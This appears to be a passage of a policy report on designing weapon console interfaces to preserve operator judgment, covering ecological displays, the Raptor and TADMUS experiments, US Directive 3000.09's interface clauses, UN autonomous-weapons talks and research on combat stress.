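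A designer could show a countdown from 17.5 seconds. An ecological display would instead draw a bar representing the 27.5 seconds until the missile reaches the line, with 10 seconds marked for the interceptor's flight and the rest left for the operator. If the launcher fails and the next one needs 8 seconds to get ready, a new segment appears and the operator's time shrinks to 9.5 seconds. A countdown would show the drop but not its cause. If the screen also draws a ten-second radio call to the same scale, the operator can see that she had time for the call before the launcher failed but no longer does.

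### The evidence behind an identity

The second purpose is to avoid shooting friendly or civilian aircraft. The analyst follows the links down from it to the task of identifying aircraft, and then to the sources used for that task, which are the IFF, the datalink, the flight plan, the radio, and the aircraft's own radar emissions and movements. Each source depends on equipment that can fail. The display element is then a short table beside the track, with a row for each source showing its latest result, the result's age and whether the source is working. Sources that share equipment would be grouped together so that the operator doesn't count them as independent.

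*A Work-Centred Approach to Seeding the Development of Design Concepts* (Chalmers and Lamoureux, 2005) describes a similar idea for the Halifax frigates. The display shows reports as points along a timeline, with separate rows for radar, electronic warfare, intercepted communications and visual identification. Operators can link points that seem to belong to the same object, and replay the sequence at up to 15 times normal speed. On the Gettysburg, such a timeline could have kept the jet's earlier IFF reply in view if an operator or the software had linked it to the new track.

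Both elements are easy to derive once the accidents are known. It is harder to say whether analysts would have thought of these elements beforehand, and a hierarchy written afterward can't prove that they would have.

The hierarchy also doesn't determine which constraints to show on the screen. Chalmers and colleagues derived 132 information requirements from their model of the frigate, far more than an operator could use in 17 seconds. In a one-day review, they found that a decision-support display the US Navy developed after the Vincennes shootdown covered only a small part of the model, mostly weapons, sensors and decoys. But they cautioned that operators did not necessarily need the missing parts. Choosing what to display requires the later phases of the analysis, or experiments with crews.

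The later phases of the analysis can weaken operator judgment. In Chalmers and Lamoureux's project, the analysis of control tasks tended to produce ideas for automating the work, such as software that picks the weapon to use against a threat. They warn that such automation could leave operators less able to solve new problems. The same analysis can support the operator if designers use it to find the information she needs at each step.

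### Military applications

In *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*, Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005) describe their analysis of a frigate as the most extensive of a naval work domain they know of. They had to extend the method because a power plant has one clear purpose and a definite boundary, while a frigate has many missions and its crew's work reaches far beyond the hull. They therefore modelled the ship, the natural environment, and outside "entities" such as aircraft and missiles, which have purposes of their own.

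In Australia, Neelam Naikar applied cognitive work analysis to the design of teams, and defence scientists built work models for an airborne early-warning and control aircraft, a flying radar and command post. Fay wrote a doctoral thesis on ecological displays for submarine sonar and for working out how a detected vessel is moving. Kilgore and Voshell (2014) designed displays for people supervising mixed teams of unmanned vehicles, intended to make highly automated vehicles easier to observe. Bennett's *Ecological interface design* (2014) reviews uses in Army command and computer network defence.

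The Army display, called Raptor, has the most useful test results. Kevin Bennett, Shannon Posey and Lawrence Shattuck described it in 2008. It shows a battalion commander a map, a timeline of the plan, the state of friendly and enemy forces, and the ratio between them on one screen. Units change colour as they run short of fuel, ammunition or vehicles. In an early experiment, officers using the full version referred to the mission plan 52 times, twice as often as those using a reduced version. They were presumably keeping the plan in mind, but that alone doesn't make decisions better.

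### What the Raptor experiment found

*Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (Hall, Shattuck and Bennett, 2012) reports that experienced Army officers did significantly better with Raptor on six of seven measures. Hall's master's thesis, *Raptor* (2009), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Sixteen officers, nearly all with combat experience, played a battalion commander in two 25-minute simulations, an attack on armoured forces in a desert and a raid on insurgents in a town. Eight used Raptor in both. The other eight used a baseline display with menus and written reports, modelled on the Army's existing system. Everyone trained for about an hour and had to get full marks on a test of their display before starting.

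The simulation stopped three times for a 22-item status report. While it ran, the officers also had to report four critical pieces of information and choose one of three prepared plans when certain conditions were met.

| Average result | Raptor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Status items correct, out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to complete a status report | 198 s | 363 s |
| Critical reports correct, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
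| Time to make a critical report | 38 s | 108 s |
| Time to choose a plan | 81 s | 94 s |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times they consulted the written orders | 0.4 | 6.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the time to choose a plan. In the raid, the baseline group chose a plan faster than the Raptor group, perhaps because they had fought in similar conditions.

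The most worrying result for a weapon may be that officers in the baseline group got only 54 percent of the status items right but thought they had done considerably better. The Raptor group estimated 94 percent and got 98. Hall added the question about confidence shortly before the experiment and had no hypothesis about it, so the result needs replication.

These effects are large for trained professionals, but they are weaker evidence for ecological design than they appear. Raptor added up the fuel, ammunition and vehicles of each company, while officers with the baseline had to open separate reports and add up the figures themselves. Hall describes the two displays as equivalent in information, but Raptor showed the timeline, the force ratio and a preview of each plan on screen, and the baseline group had to find or calculate these from a binder of orders. That largely explains why they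 opened the binder more often. An ordinary table with the same totals might have produced much of the gain. Shattuck also helped create Raptor and supervised the thesis, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The experiment also did not show that Raptor improves decisions, because nobody in either group chose a wrong plan. Hall suggests that the decision was too easy, since each simulation had only one choice and the orders listed the conditions for it. The experiment did show that Raptor gave officers better information sooner and with less effort, two of the things operator judgment needs.

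### Unforeseen events

The main claim for ecological displays is that they help most in situations nobody planned for. The Raptor experiment couldn't test this because the orders contained every plan and its trigger.

Better evidence comes from licensed nuclear power operators working in a realistic setting, a full-scope plant simulator. As the theory predicts, they were markedly better at monitoring for unanticipated events with ecological displays than with displays laid out like a diagram of the plant, but did equally well with both on other kinds of task.

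The method may not carry over to weapons. Energy and mass in a reactor have to balance, so a display of the balance shows even a leak that nobody foresaw. Aircraft obey physical laws too, but those laws don't reveal intent. An airliner and a fighter can climb at the same rate in the same place. According to Chalmers and colleagues, sensors on the Halifax frigate already supplied most of the information at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as location. Information near the top, such as an aircraft's probable mission, would have to come from models or software that combines data. For air defence, then, the method is strongest on questions such as how long the operator can wait and what an interceptor can reach, and weakest on what the other pilot intends to do, which is often what the operator most wants to know.

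### Cost and disagreement between analysts

After a year's work on the frigate, Chalmers and colleagues concluded that a complete model would take significant time and money, and recommended concentrating on selected parts. Chalmers and Lamoureux later interviewed three teams of operators over a day and a half, and within just three weeks four analysts had produced an integrated display concept. But they could build on the earlier model, and a concept takes much less time and money to produce than a display that crews have tested.

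A more basic worry is that two teams of analysts might model the same ship differently and so design different screens. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, compared independently built models of two command and control settings. They found similar content and types of element, and took this as support for the method. This is reassuring about the models, but two designers could still draw very different screens from the same model.

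Analysts sometimes have to work to reach agreement. Chalmers and Lamoureux's four analysts each placed the operators' statements in the hierarchy separately, then met to settle their differences, sometimes rewording a statement to match their interpretation. Morten Lind, who worked with Rasmussen on the early versions of the method, has objected that the method has no set process for building or checking a model. For a weapon, designers could reduce the risk of errors in the model by having a second team model the station independently and investigating anything that only one team included.

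### When the sensors are wrong

An ecological display combines measurements, so one bad reading can distort the whole picture. Hall points out that faulty sensors, flawed data fusion and poor displays can each misrepresent the battlefield before the commander looks at it. In the time bar, a radar measurement of 17.5 seconds' warning could mean 15 seconds if the missile's true speed is 10 percent higher than measured, or almost 21 if it is 10 percent lower. A bar with a sharp edge hides that range. The designer could shade the uncertain part and start the warning at 15 seconds, which protects the ship but may give the operator less time to identify a friend than she actually has.

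The constraints can also expose an error. Suppose a track number passes from one aircraft to another 100 kilometres away, and the next report arrives a minute later. The two positions imply a speed of about 1,700 metres a second, which no airliner can reach. A display that compares each report with what the aircraft could physically do would flag the jump. It might have helped the Vincennes crew, if they did read the data for a different aircraft. It would not catch a physically plausible error, such as an IFF reply from another aircraft nearby.

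Neither the Raptor experiment nor the nuclear one required anyone to decide whether to fire on a particular object. A better test for weapons would give two groups of air-defence crews the same information, one group in an ecological display and the other in a plain table, and let a sensor fail without telling them. The experimenters could then count the friendly aircraft each group shot down and the missiles each let through.

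## Standards and requirements for weapon interfaces

A weapon's screen shows a time bar or an evidence table only if the buyer requests it or the maker chooses to include it. Buyers make most of these requests during procurement, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute note for a March 2026 event, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They can request anything from a general aim to a specific number.

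### Four kinds of rule

A policy duty sets an aim and makes someone responsible for it. A process standard lists work developers must do, such as testing a prototype with users. A design criterion fixes a property of the product, such as the size of its lettering. A testable requirement specifies a result that a particular product either achieves or does not.

The table applies all four to an operator's need to know whether her battery is about to fire by itself, a need that arose in the 2003 loss of the F/A-18.

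| Kind of rule | Example | How a bad console could still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy duty | The interface makes the system's status clear | A small "AUTO" lamp on a side panel arguably does that |
| Process standard | The developer analyses operators' tasks and tests a prototype with them | The developer does both, then ships the faults the test found |
| Design criterion | Operators can read every status label from their seats | The label is legible but leaves out the state of the launchers |
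| Testable requirement | 95 percent of operators can say within 3 seconds whether the battery will fire | The test omits the situation that comes up in war |

Suppose a contract contains only the policy duty. The contractor fits the lamp, and the army's testers find that operators overlook it. The contractor replies that the lamp is installed and works, and offers to move it for a fee. The contract sets no numerical requirement for the army to enforce, and the army has a delivery date to meet, so it accepts the console and adds a slide about the lamp to the training course. The next crew can still make the same mistake, even though nobody has broken a rule.

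### The directive's interface clauses

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give "transparent feedback on system status", and to provide "clear procedures" for switching functions on and off.

The first clause is the most useful because it includes an example, which is that the interface can clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display would have addressed the confusion Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case. The clause is weak in its use of the word "trained", because it does not specify how much training designers should assume. The services must certify that operators are trained, but a console that takes a year to learn is understandable only to operators who have had that year, and training can be cut,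 as the Army did with Patriot after 1991.

The second clause covers the state of the weapon system, not what its sensors detect. A warning that the IFF has failed is system status, but the fact that Flight 655 was climbing is not. None of the three clauses requires the interface to show evidence about the target. Elsewhere the directive calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers who have a week to do so.

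Under the third clause, a procedure can be clear and still be too slow to stop a launch. None of the three clauses includes time, which is one of the four conditions for judgment.

The interface requirement is enforced less consistently than its wording suggests. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Only the second review mentions the interface, when the consoles already exist and are expensive to change. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. So are operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, a group that probably includes the airfield battery. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can also waive the reviews, in which case the interface requirement still applies but the senior officials do not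 check it.

The drafters seem to have recognized that the duty was too vague for engineers to build to. They told the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for everything in the weapon except its AI. Two offices share the job of writing requirements that apply the Pentagon's ethical principles to the AI itself. A screen that shows a classifier's confidence falls partly under each set of requirements.

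The rules on software updates have a similar gap. Testers must look for any new "operating state" and, if the Pentagon's test office directs it, find out how the system behaves in that state. But the rules don't require them to check whether an operator can tell which state the system is in, which also matters for preventing mode confusion.

### What the standards add

The more detailed documents each cover a different part of the work, roughly as follows. The years identify editions, and because the issuing bodies revise the documents, a contract has to name the edition.

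| Document | Kind | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-1472 (revision H, 2020) | Design criteria | Properties of displays, controls, labels and alarms, including protection against accidental use | Which information a given decision needs |
| MIL-STD-46855 (revision A, 2011) | Process | A human engineering programme in which the contractor analyses tasks and workload, contributes to the design and tests it | How good the result has to be |
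| MIL-STD-882 (revision E, 2012) | Process | Finding hazards, rating their severity and probability, reducing them, and having an authorized official accept the remaining risk | What an operator needs in order to judge a target |
| US Defense Department Instruction 5000.95 (2022) | Policy duty and process | Human systems integration throughout a programme | Features of any particular display |
| ISO 9241-210 (2019) | Civil process | Studying users and their setting, specifying their needs, designing, evaluating and repeating | Pass marks, and anything specific to weapons |
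| British Defence Standard 00-251 (2016) | Mainly process | Planned human factors work by suppliers, who also manage risks that involve people | Pass marks for a particular weapon |

Human systems integration is the engineering discipline that fits a system's equipment, staffing and training to the people who use it. The instruction puts these under one plan because a saving in one can increase the demands on another. For example, a unit with one operator cannot use a console that needs two. In 2024, Britain also issued JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI that sets duties at a level above the standard.

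MIL-STD-882 contains the most useful idea in the table for preserving judgment, a ranking of remedies for hazards. Developers should remove a hazard if they can. If they can't, they should change the design to reduce it, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last.

One possible remedy for the F/A-18 case is a design change that returns the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers leave standby. Others are a warning that previews the launch and training crews to remember the mode. The best-documented changes after the 2003 losses were extra approvals, extra oversight and new lessons, which are all near the bottom of the ranking.

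None of these documents sets out what a designer should ask an air-defence crew. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists questions to put to operators and general requirements to adapt for qualities such as observability, predictability and directability. These give a designer much more to work from than the phrase "transparent feedback". But the requirements are general, so someone still has to work out specifics such as how many seconds a Patriot crew has to act.

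### Writing a requirement that a console can fail

Here is the clause on system status, rewritten for the airfield battery. The figures are invented, but each has a reason.

| Part | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Operators who finished the ordinary course 6 to 12 months ago and have never used the prototype | The maker's own staff know the console too well |
| Scenario | The launchers go from standby to ready during a raid, with 30 tracks on the screen. The battery is in automatic mode in half the trials | The same guess every time scores only 50 percent |
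| Time limit | The operator says within 3 seconds whether the battery will fire without another order | She needs time left to stop it |
| Error limit | No more than 5 percent of answers are wrong or late, counted separately for each mode | The two errors have different victims |
| Degraded condition | The same limits apply with the datalink down and one screen dead | Crews under attack lose equipment |

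If the console warns the operator five seconds before a launch, pressing "hold" takes one second and the order takes another to reach the launcher, she has three seconds to understand the warning. If the order took four seconds to arrive, she would have none. Restoring her three seconds would require an eight-second warning, which would delay every automatic launch by three seconds, and a missile at 800 metres a second covers 2.4 kilometres in that time. Writing the three seconds into the requirements makes the army weigh the operator's time against the launch delay before it buys the console.

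The error limit needs two counts because an operator who wrongly thinks the battery will wait for her can lose a friendly aircraft, while one who wrongly thinks it will fire by itself can let a missile through. (Showing an error rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 59 operators without a single mistake, so the limit also sets the size of the test.)

An average would hide the failures that matter. If 90 operators answer in one second and ten take 12 seconds, the average is 2.1 seconds, well within the limit, but one operator in ten answers too late to stop the launch. Averaging accuracy over a whole shift is worse, because if the battery is about to fire in one check out of 100, an operator who always answers "no" is right 99 percent of the time.

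Satisfaction scores do not measure how well people perform with an interface. The Raptor and Buçinca experiments showed that people can overrate their own performance with a poor display, and that those who like a system more can do worse when its advice is wrong.

This requirement covers only one need. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have passed the test, because they knew their battery would fire and intended it to. Identification needs its own requirement, which should test crews with a friendly aircraft that does not respond to IFF and limit how many crews shoot it down. It should also limit how many incoming missiles crews fail to engage, because otherwise a console that discouraged all firing would pass.

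### How Patriot's problems outlived the process

Patriot shows the limits of process. The Army had a formal human systems integration programme, MANPRINT, from the 1980s. In 1992, Hawley, who has reviewed 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot, warned against relying on the automatic mode. That was more than a decade before the war in which Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. Exercises before the war had also shown that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed badly. Crews testing later software upgrades still had similar incidents.

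Several explanations are plausible. A human-factors specialist can usually report a problem but cannot stop a weapon from entering service. Calling the problem a training matter moves the fix to another budget, where the Army may cut it. Reviewers also tend to judge each upgrade as a change to the previous version, so they never reconsider a basic choice such as Patriot's all-or-none automation. Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War also looked like proof that the design worked. The public record doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

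A requirement with a pass mark would have helped with some of this, because a failed test is harder to ignore than a memo, but not if the Army had written the test scenario around mass missile attacks, which Patriot's displays were suited to. Raytheon could then have said, as it did in 2005, that the system performed as designed.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. The Pentagon could do the same for known interface faults, and could also rule that certain faults block fielding until a named senior official accepts the risk.

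### The order to update the directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026). The memorandum, published by the White House as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the defense secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review the directive every year. Some accounts describe the memorandum as ordering only a review.

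No new text seems to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 clauses remain the latest public ones. Just Security described the update as pending in the summer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new military command for drones and robots but mentions no milestones concerning the directive. There may be an unpublished update, since the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

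The memorandum gives little sign of what would happen to them, and it mentions neither interfaces nor human judgment. In effect, it calls for AI that "respects the chain of command" and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition overlaps with the clauses on status and deactivation, but an engineer watching a data feed could satisfy it as well as an operator could. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. If those methods include people, they could affect interfaces more than the update would.

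Just Security's proposals for the update concern definitions, such as how tightly bounded a target group must be. The interface clauses deserve at least as much attention, because the April doctrine describes a future shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But people notice least when they are monitoring, so that role depends most on what the screen shows.

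### The interface clause in the UN talks

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. An expert group kept a draft of the points on which it had provisionally agreed. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and training to promote responsibility and reduce unintended engagements.

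The draft provision is weaker than the American clause in two ways. It uses "should", while the neighbouring paragraphs on accountability use "must". It also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks, whereas the American directive covers semi-autonomous weapons too. The draft would probably exclude Console B, where the software labels a track and the operator presses a button to approve the shot.

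Under other paragraphs, states should reduce automation bias (people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking) "as much as possible". They should also ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Because of the "or", a weapon that destroys itself after an hour would comply even if no operator could stop it before then.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the paragraph that contains the interface clause. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the drafters had cut a call for the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, and "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. By July the text again included similar words, but applied them to how the weapons operate, according to the International Committee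 of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC also praised the draft's requirement for testing in realistic and variable environments. Its paper does not quote an interface clause, so the December wording shows what states had provisionally accepted then, not necessarily what they adopted.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, however, Türkiye stated that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

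The review conference that followed ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Nothing changes for designers before 2028, and even if a binding instrument required systems to be "understandable", someone would still have to define that in measurable terms, such as seconds and error rates.

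### Whether compliance preserves judgment

The stated purpose of the directive's three interface clauses is for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions". Compliance doesn't ensure that they can, because a console can meet all three clauses and still leave an operator without evidence about the target or time to consider it.

The directive's stronger test requires reviewing officials to verify, before fielding, that interfaces, training and tactics "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. A good demonstration would be evidence of this, but the directive does not say what counts as one. The form would look much the same whether the test used the manufacturer's best operators in calm conditions or 59 tired soldiers in a simulated raid. Compliance therefore preserves judgment about as well as the underlying requirements and tests do. Buyers told that a weapon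 complies should ask which scenario the crews faced and how many crews failed.

Manufacturers can object that detailed rules slow improvement. The White House shares this worry, and in its memorandum it blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for the slow adoption of AI. The objection is sound when design criteria outlive the technology they were written for. If a rule fixes the colour and position of a warning, a firm with a better warning has to ask for an exception before using it. People also die when delay keeps troops waiting for a defence against drones.

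This objection is much weaker against requirements that specify a result. The 3-second limit doesn't restrict the choice of lamps, colours or menus, so a firm can redesign the whole screen and still comply if operators meet the limit. Testing is harder, because a firm that updates its software every two weeks cannot borrow 59 operators each time. Automated tests, which the directive favours where feasible, can show that a hold order still reaches the launcher but not that operators understand the screen.

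A sensible compromise is to repeat the full test only when an update changes what the weapon can do by itself, what the operator sees about it, or how she stops it, and to test other updates with a handful of operators. The counter-drone memo similarly bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, and it lets them grant interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is manageable. The effect of this rule depends on what counts as material. Moving launchers from standby to ready was a routine order in 2003, and an engineer could easily class a new default for that switch as minor.

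## What tests show about these features under combat stress

Limits such as 3 seconds and 5 percent mean little until testers decide how frightened, tired and busy the operators should be. Combat stress covers several pressures, and an interface that works under one may fail under another.

### Five kinds of stress

| Pressure | Attention | Memory | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | The operator checks fewer sources | She has no time to note or repeat numbers | She decides on whatever evidence she has |
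| Threat | Danger signs crowd out other information | Past attacks come to mind first | It tends to fall |
| Fatigue | It lapses for seconds at a time | She forgets what happened earlier in the watch | It may move either way |
| Noise | Radio calls go unheard | Similar-sounding track numbers get mixed up | Little direct effect |
| Overload | She fixes on one track | She attaches details to the wrong track | She falls back on her first impression |

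The entries for fatigue and noise come from general knowledge of human performance. Tests of weapon displays tend to use time pressure and overload because simulators can create both cheaply.

In the signal detection model, time pressure and threat impair judgment in different ways. If evidence accumulates steadily, the separation $d'$ between threats and harmless objects grows with the square root of the time available, so halving the time reduces it, for example, from 2 to about 1.4. Being under threat can lower the operator's threshold $c$ for judging an object to be a threat, even when the evidence is unchanged.

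| Condition | $d'$ | $c$ | Harmless objects fired on | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Half the time | 1.4 | 0.7 | 24% | 24% |
| Under threat | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |

Operators who are rushed fire more wrongful shots and also fail more often to shoot when they should. A display that delivers evidence faster could help them. Fear also increases wrongful shots, but it reduces failures to shoot, and a faster display may not help frightened operators because they may already have all the evidence they need. Testers who count only wrongful shots can't tell whether hurry or fear is the problem.

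### The Navy's programme after the Vincennes

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) because a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress contributed to the shooting down of Flight 655. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) evaluated the resulting display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, which is one of the fullest public evaluations of any air-defence display.

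The researchers first watched experienced officers use existing equipment in simulated coastal missions. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, regardless of what they learned later. A separate analysis found that officers matched events to familiar patterns in 87 percent of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, and built a story to explain what they saw in another 12 percent. The designers tried to support both ways of reasoning.

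| Part of the display | What it showed | Mistake it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track Profile | An aircraft's height and distance over time, with weapon ranges | Remembering a climb as a descent |
| Response Manager | Planned responses and the best time for each | Forgetting the next step |
| Basis for Assessment | Evidence for and against the threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Keeping a first impression |
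| Track Priority List | The most urgent tracks in order | Fixing on one track |

Eight expert teams then tested an early version. The experiment focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who work together on decisions to engage. Each team played two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which teams faced a very large number of tracks, many of them ambiguous, in a short time.

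At set moments, the testers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they exchanged less sensor data by voice. They did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar.

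These are good results for professionals using a display they had only just learned, but Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the error that started the programme. Without that number, the increase in defensive action could mean that teams had better evidence or just that they had a lower threshold for acting. The number of warnings did not change, which is slight evidence against a lower threshold, since a generally more aggressive team would presumably have warned more aircraft too. However, some of the experts who scored the runs doubted that warnings were a useful measure in these scenarios.

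The experiment also can't show that the display helps more under stress than in calm conditions, because it had no calm scenarios for comparison. The statistical analysis of voice messages seems to treat 16 pairs of runs as independent, although they came from only eight teams. This would make the result look more certain than it is.

The researchers also lacked the resources to test the parts of the display separately. Officers rated Basis for Assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft but spent most of their time on other parts, so the case for it depends on what they said about it. St. John later tested one part, the Response Manager, on its own in an experiment with naval officers, comparing a list of responses for all aircraft with shorter lists tailored to each type. A short list reduces clutter but can hide the right response, especially if someone has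 misjudged the type of aircraft.

The designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, but their software ranked the tracks and assessed how threatening each was. Officers asked to be able to override both the rankings and the assessments. A display meant to leave decisions to people should have allowed this from the start.

A scenario designed to be stressful may not actually stress the people in it. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analysed another TADMUS experiment, in which six teams of five played two high-stress and two low-stress scenarios. Training changed how well the teams performed, but Green found no conclusive effect of stress level. The high-stress scenarios may not have been hard enough, or six teams may have been too few to show a difference. Before claiming that a display works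 under stress, testers should check that operators were stressed by recording their heart rate or their performance on a simple side task.

### Police officers who could be shot

Nieuwenhuys and others added physical threat in *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012). Thirty-six police officers faced suspects on video who appeared suddenly and either had a gun and fired or had no gun and surrendered. A cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers in the high-anxiety condition but was off in the low-anxiety condition.

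With the cannon on, officers shot more often at surrendering suspects, responded faster to suspects with guns, and shot less accurately. In the model, this corresponds to a lower threshold. The officers' eye movements did not appear to change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see and less on what was in front of them.

Making evidence easier to find helps people who are looking in the wrong place, but it may do much less for those who look in the right place and act on their fears anyway. Consistent with this, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) found that anxious officers shot an approaching suspect earlier, although they judged the distance no differently.

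An operator who believes a missile is coming at her, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did, probably shifts in the same direction as the police officers in these experiments, but the size of their shift doesn't carry over to her. The officers decide alone and almost at once, by looking at a person, while an air-defence crew has perhaps a minute, works from symbols and can ask other people. The loss of shooting accuracy matters little at a console, where the interceptor guides itself. A drone crew on another continent is not under physical threat, though it may fear for the soldiers it is protecting.

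A safeguard that relies on one crew member speaking up needs a console trial in which the crew is afraid, because anxiety may impair communication. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, found that more anxious officers communicated worse and applied force less proportionately during an arrest. This is a correlation, and struggling with an arrest could itself make an officer anxious.

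Confirmation steps also need testing under stress. *Sitting duck or scaredy-cat* (Nieuwenhuys, Weber and colleagues, 2017) compared stepping aside before shooting with shooting before stepping aside. Officers preferred to step first, which left them less anxious and more accurate, but a second experiment indicated that it also raised their chance of being hit. The paper suggests that holding back a preferred response under threat may increase anxiety and harm shooting. A console that makes a frightened operator type a reason before firing might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

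Practice under threat can reduce some of the harm that stress does to performance. In *Training with anxiety* (2011), by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 27 officers trained either against an opponent who shot back with coloured soap cartridges or against one who didn't. Afterwards, threat no longer reduced the accuracy of those whose opponent had shot back. The experiment measured accuracy, which is a different skill from deciding whether to shoot.

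### Soldiers with target recognition

Few public trials have involved soldiers, and readers can easily mistake what a recent one tested. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) used part of a larger US Army Research Laboratory project. Twenty-eight soldiers, in two teams of 14, controlled simulated combat vehicles through ten missions. Software highlighted enemy forces on the gunners' screens.

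The highlighting was available in every mission, so the results can't show its effect. The experimenters varied a different aid, which suggested when soldiers should switch tasks or commanders should order a manoeuvre. They did not report how often gunners fired at the wrong thing. They measured performance by mission time, which a gunner could have improved by shooting at everything the software highlighted.

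Their main result was an efficiency score, which is standardized performance minus standardized workload:

$$E = z_{\text{performance}} - z_{\text{workload}}.$$

The task-switching aid raised one team's average score from −0.27 to −0.07 and the other's from −0.70 to 0. Commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners. A team's score can rise by a full point with no change in performance if its members find the work one standard deviation easier. Easier work is useful on a long mission, but the higher scores are not evidence of better decisions.

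The confidence-display experiment by Gardony and colleagues came closer to testing operator judgment because it counted soldiers' wrong answers. A useful next trial would switch target recognition on and off, mislabel some civilians as enemies, and record every shot. It would also need scenes with nobody to shoot, which Graybeal's experiment with markers lacked.

### Separating the display from the training

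TADMUS ended with an experiment that combined its display with its training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment, which involved 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams had both the display and the training, and the other eight, the controls, had neither. Mullins and Fiore report that teams with decision support had positive efficiency scores and control teams had negative ones.

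The combination appears to have worked, but we can't tell from this study design how much each part contributed. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign officers to the two conditions. A test with four groups would separate the effects. The percentages below are invented and show the share of crews that fire on a friendly aircraft.

| | Ordinary training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Old display | 20% | 14% |
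| New display | 15% | 5% |

The new display alone removes 5 percentage points and the extra training alone removes 6. Together they remove 15, so 4 points come from the combination, perhaps because trained crews know what to do with the extra evidence. Researchers who tested only the group with neither change (20 percent) and the group with both (5 percent) would find the 15-point drop but couldn't tell how much each change contributed. An army that then bought the display without the extra training would get only 5 of the 15 points it expected.

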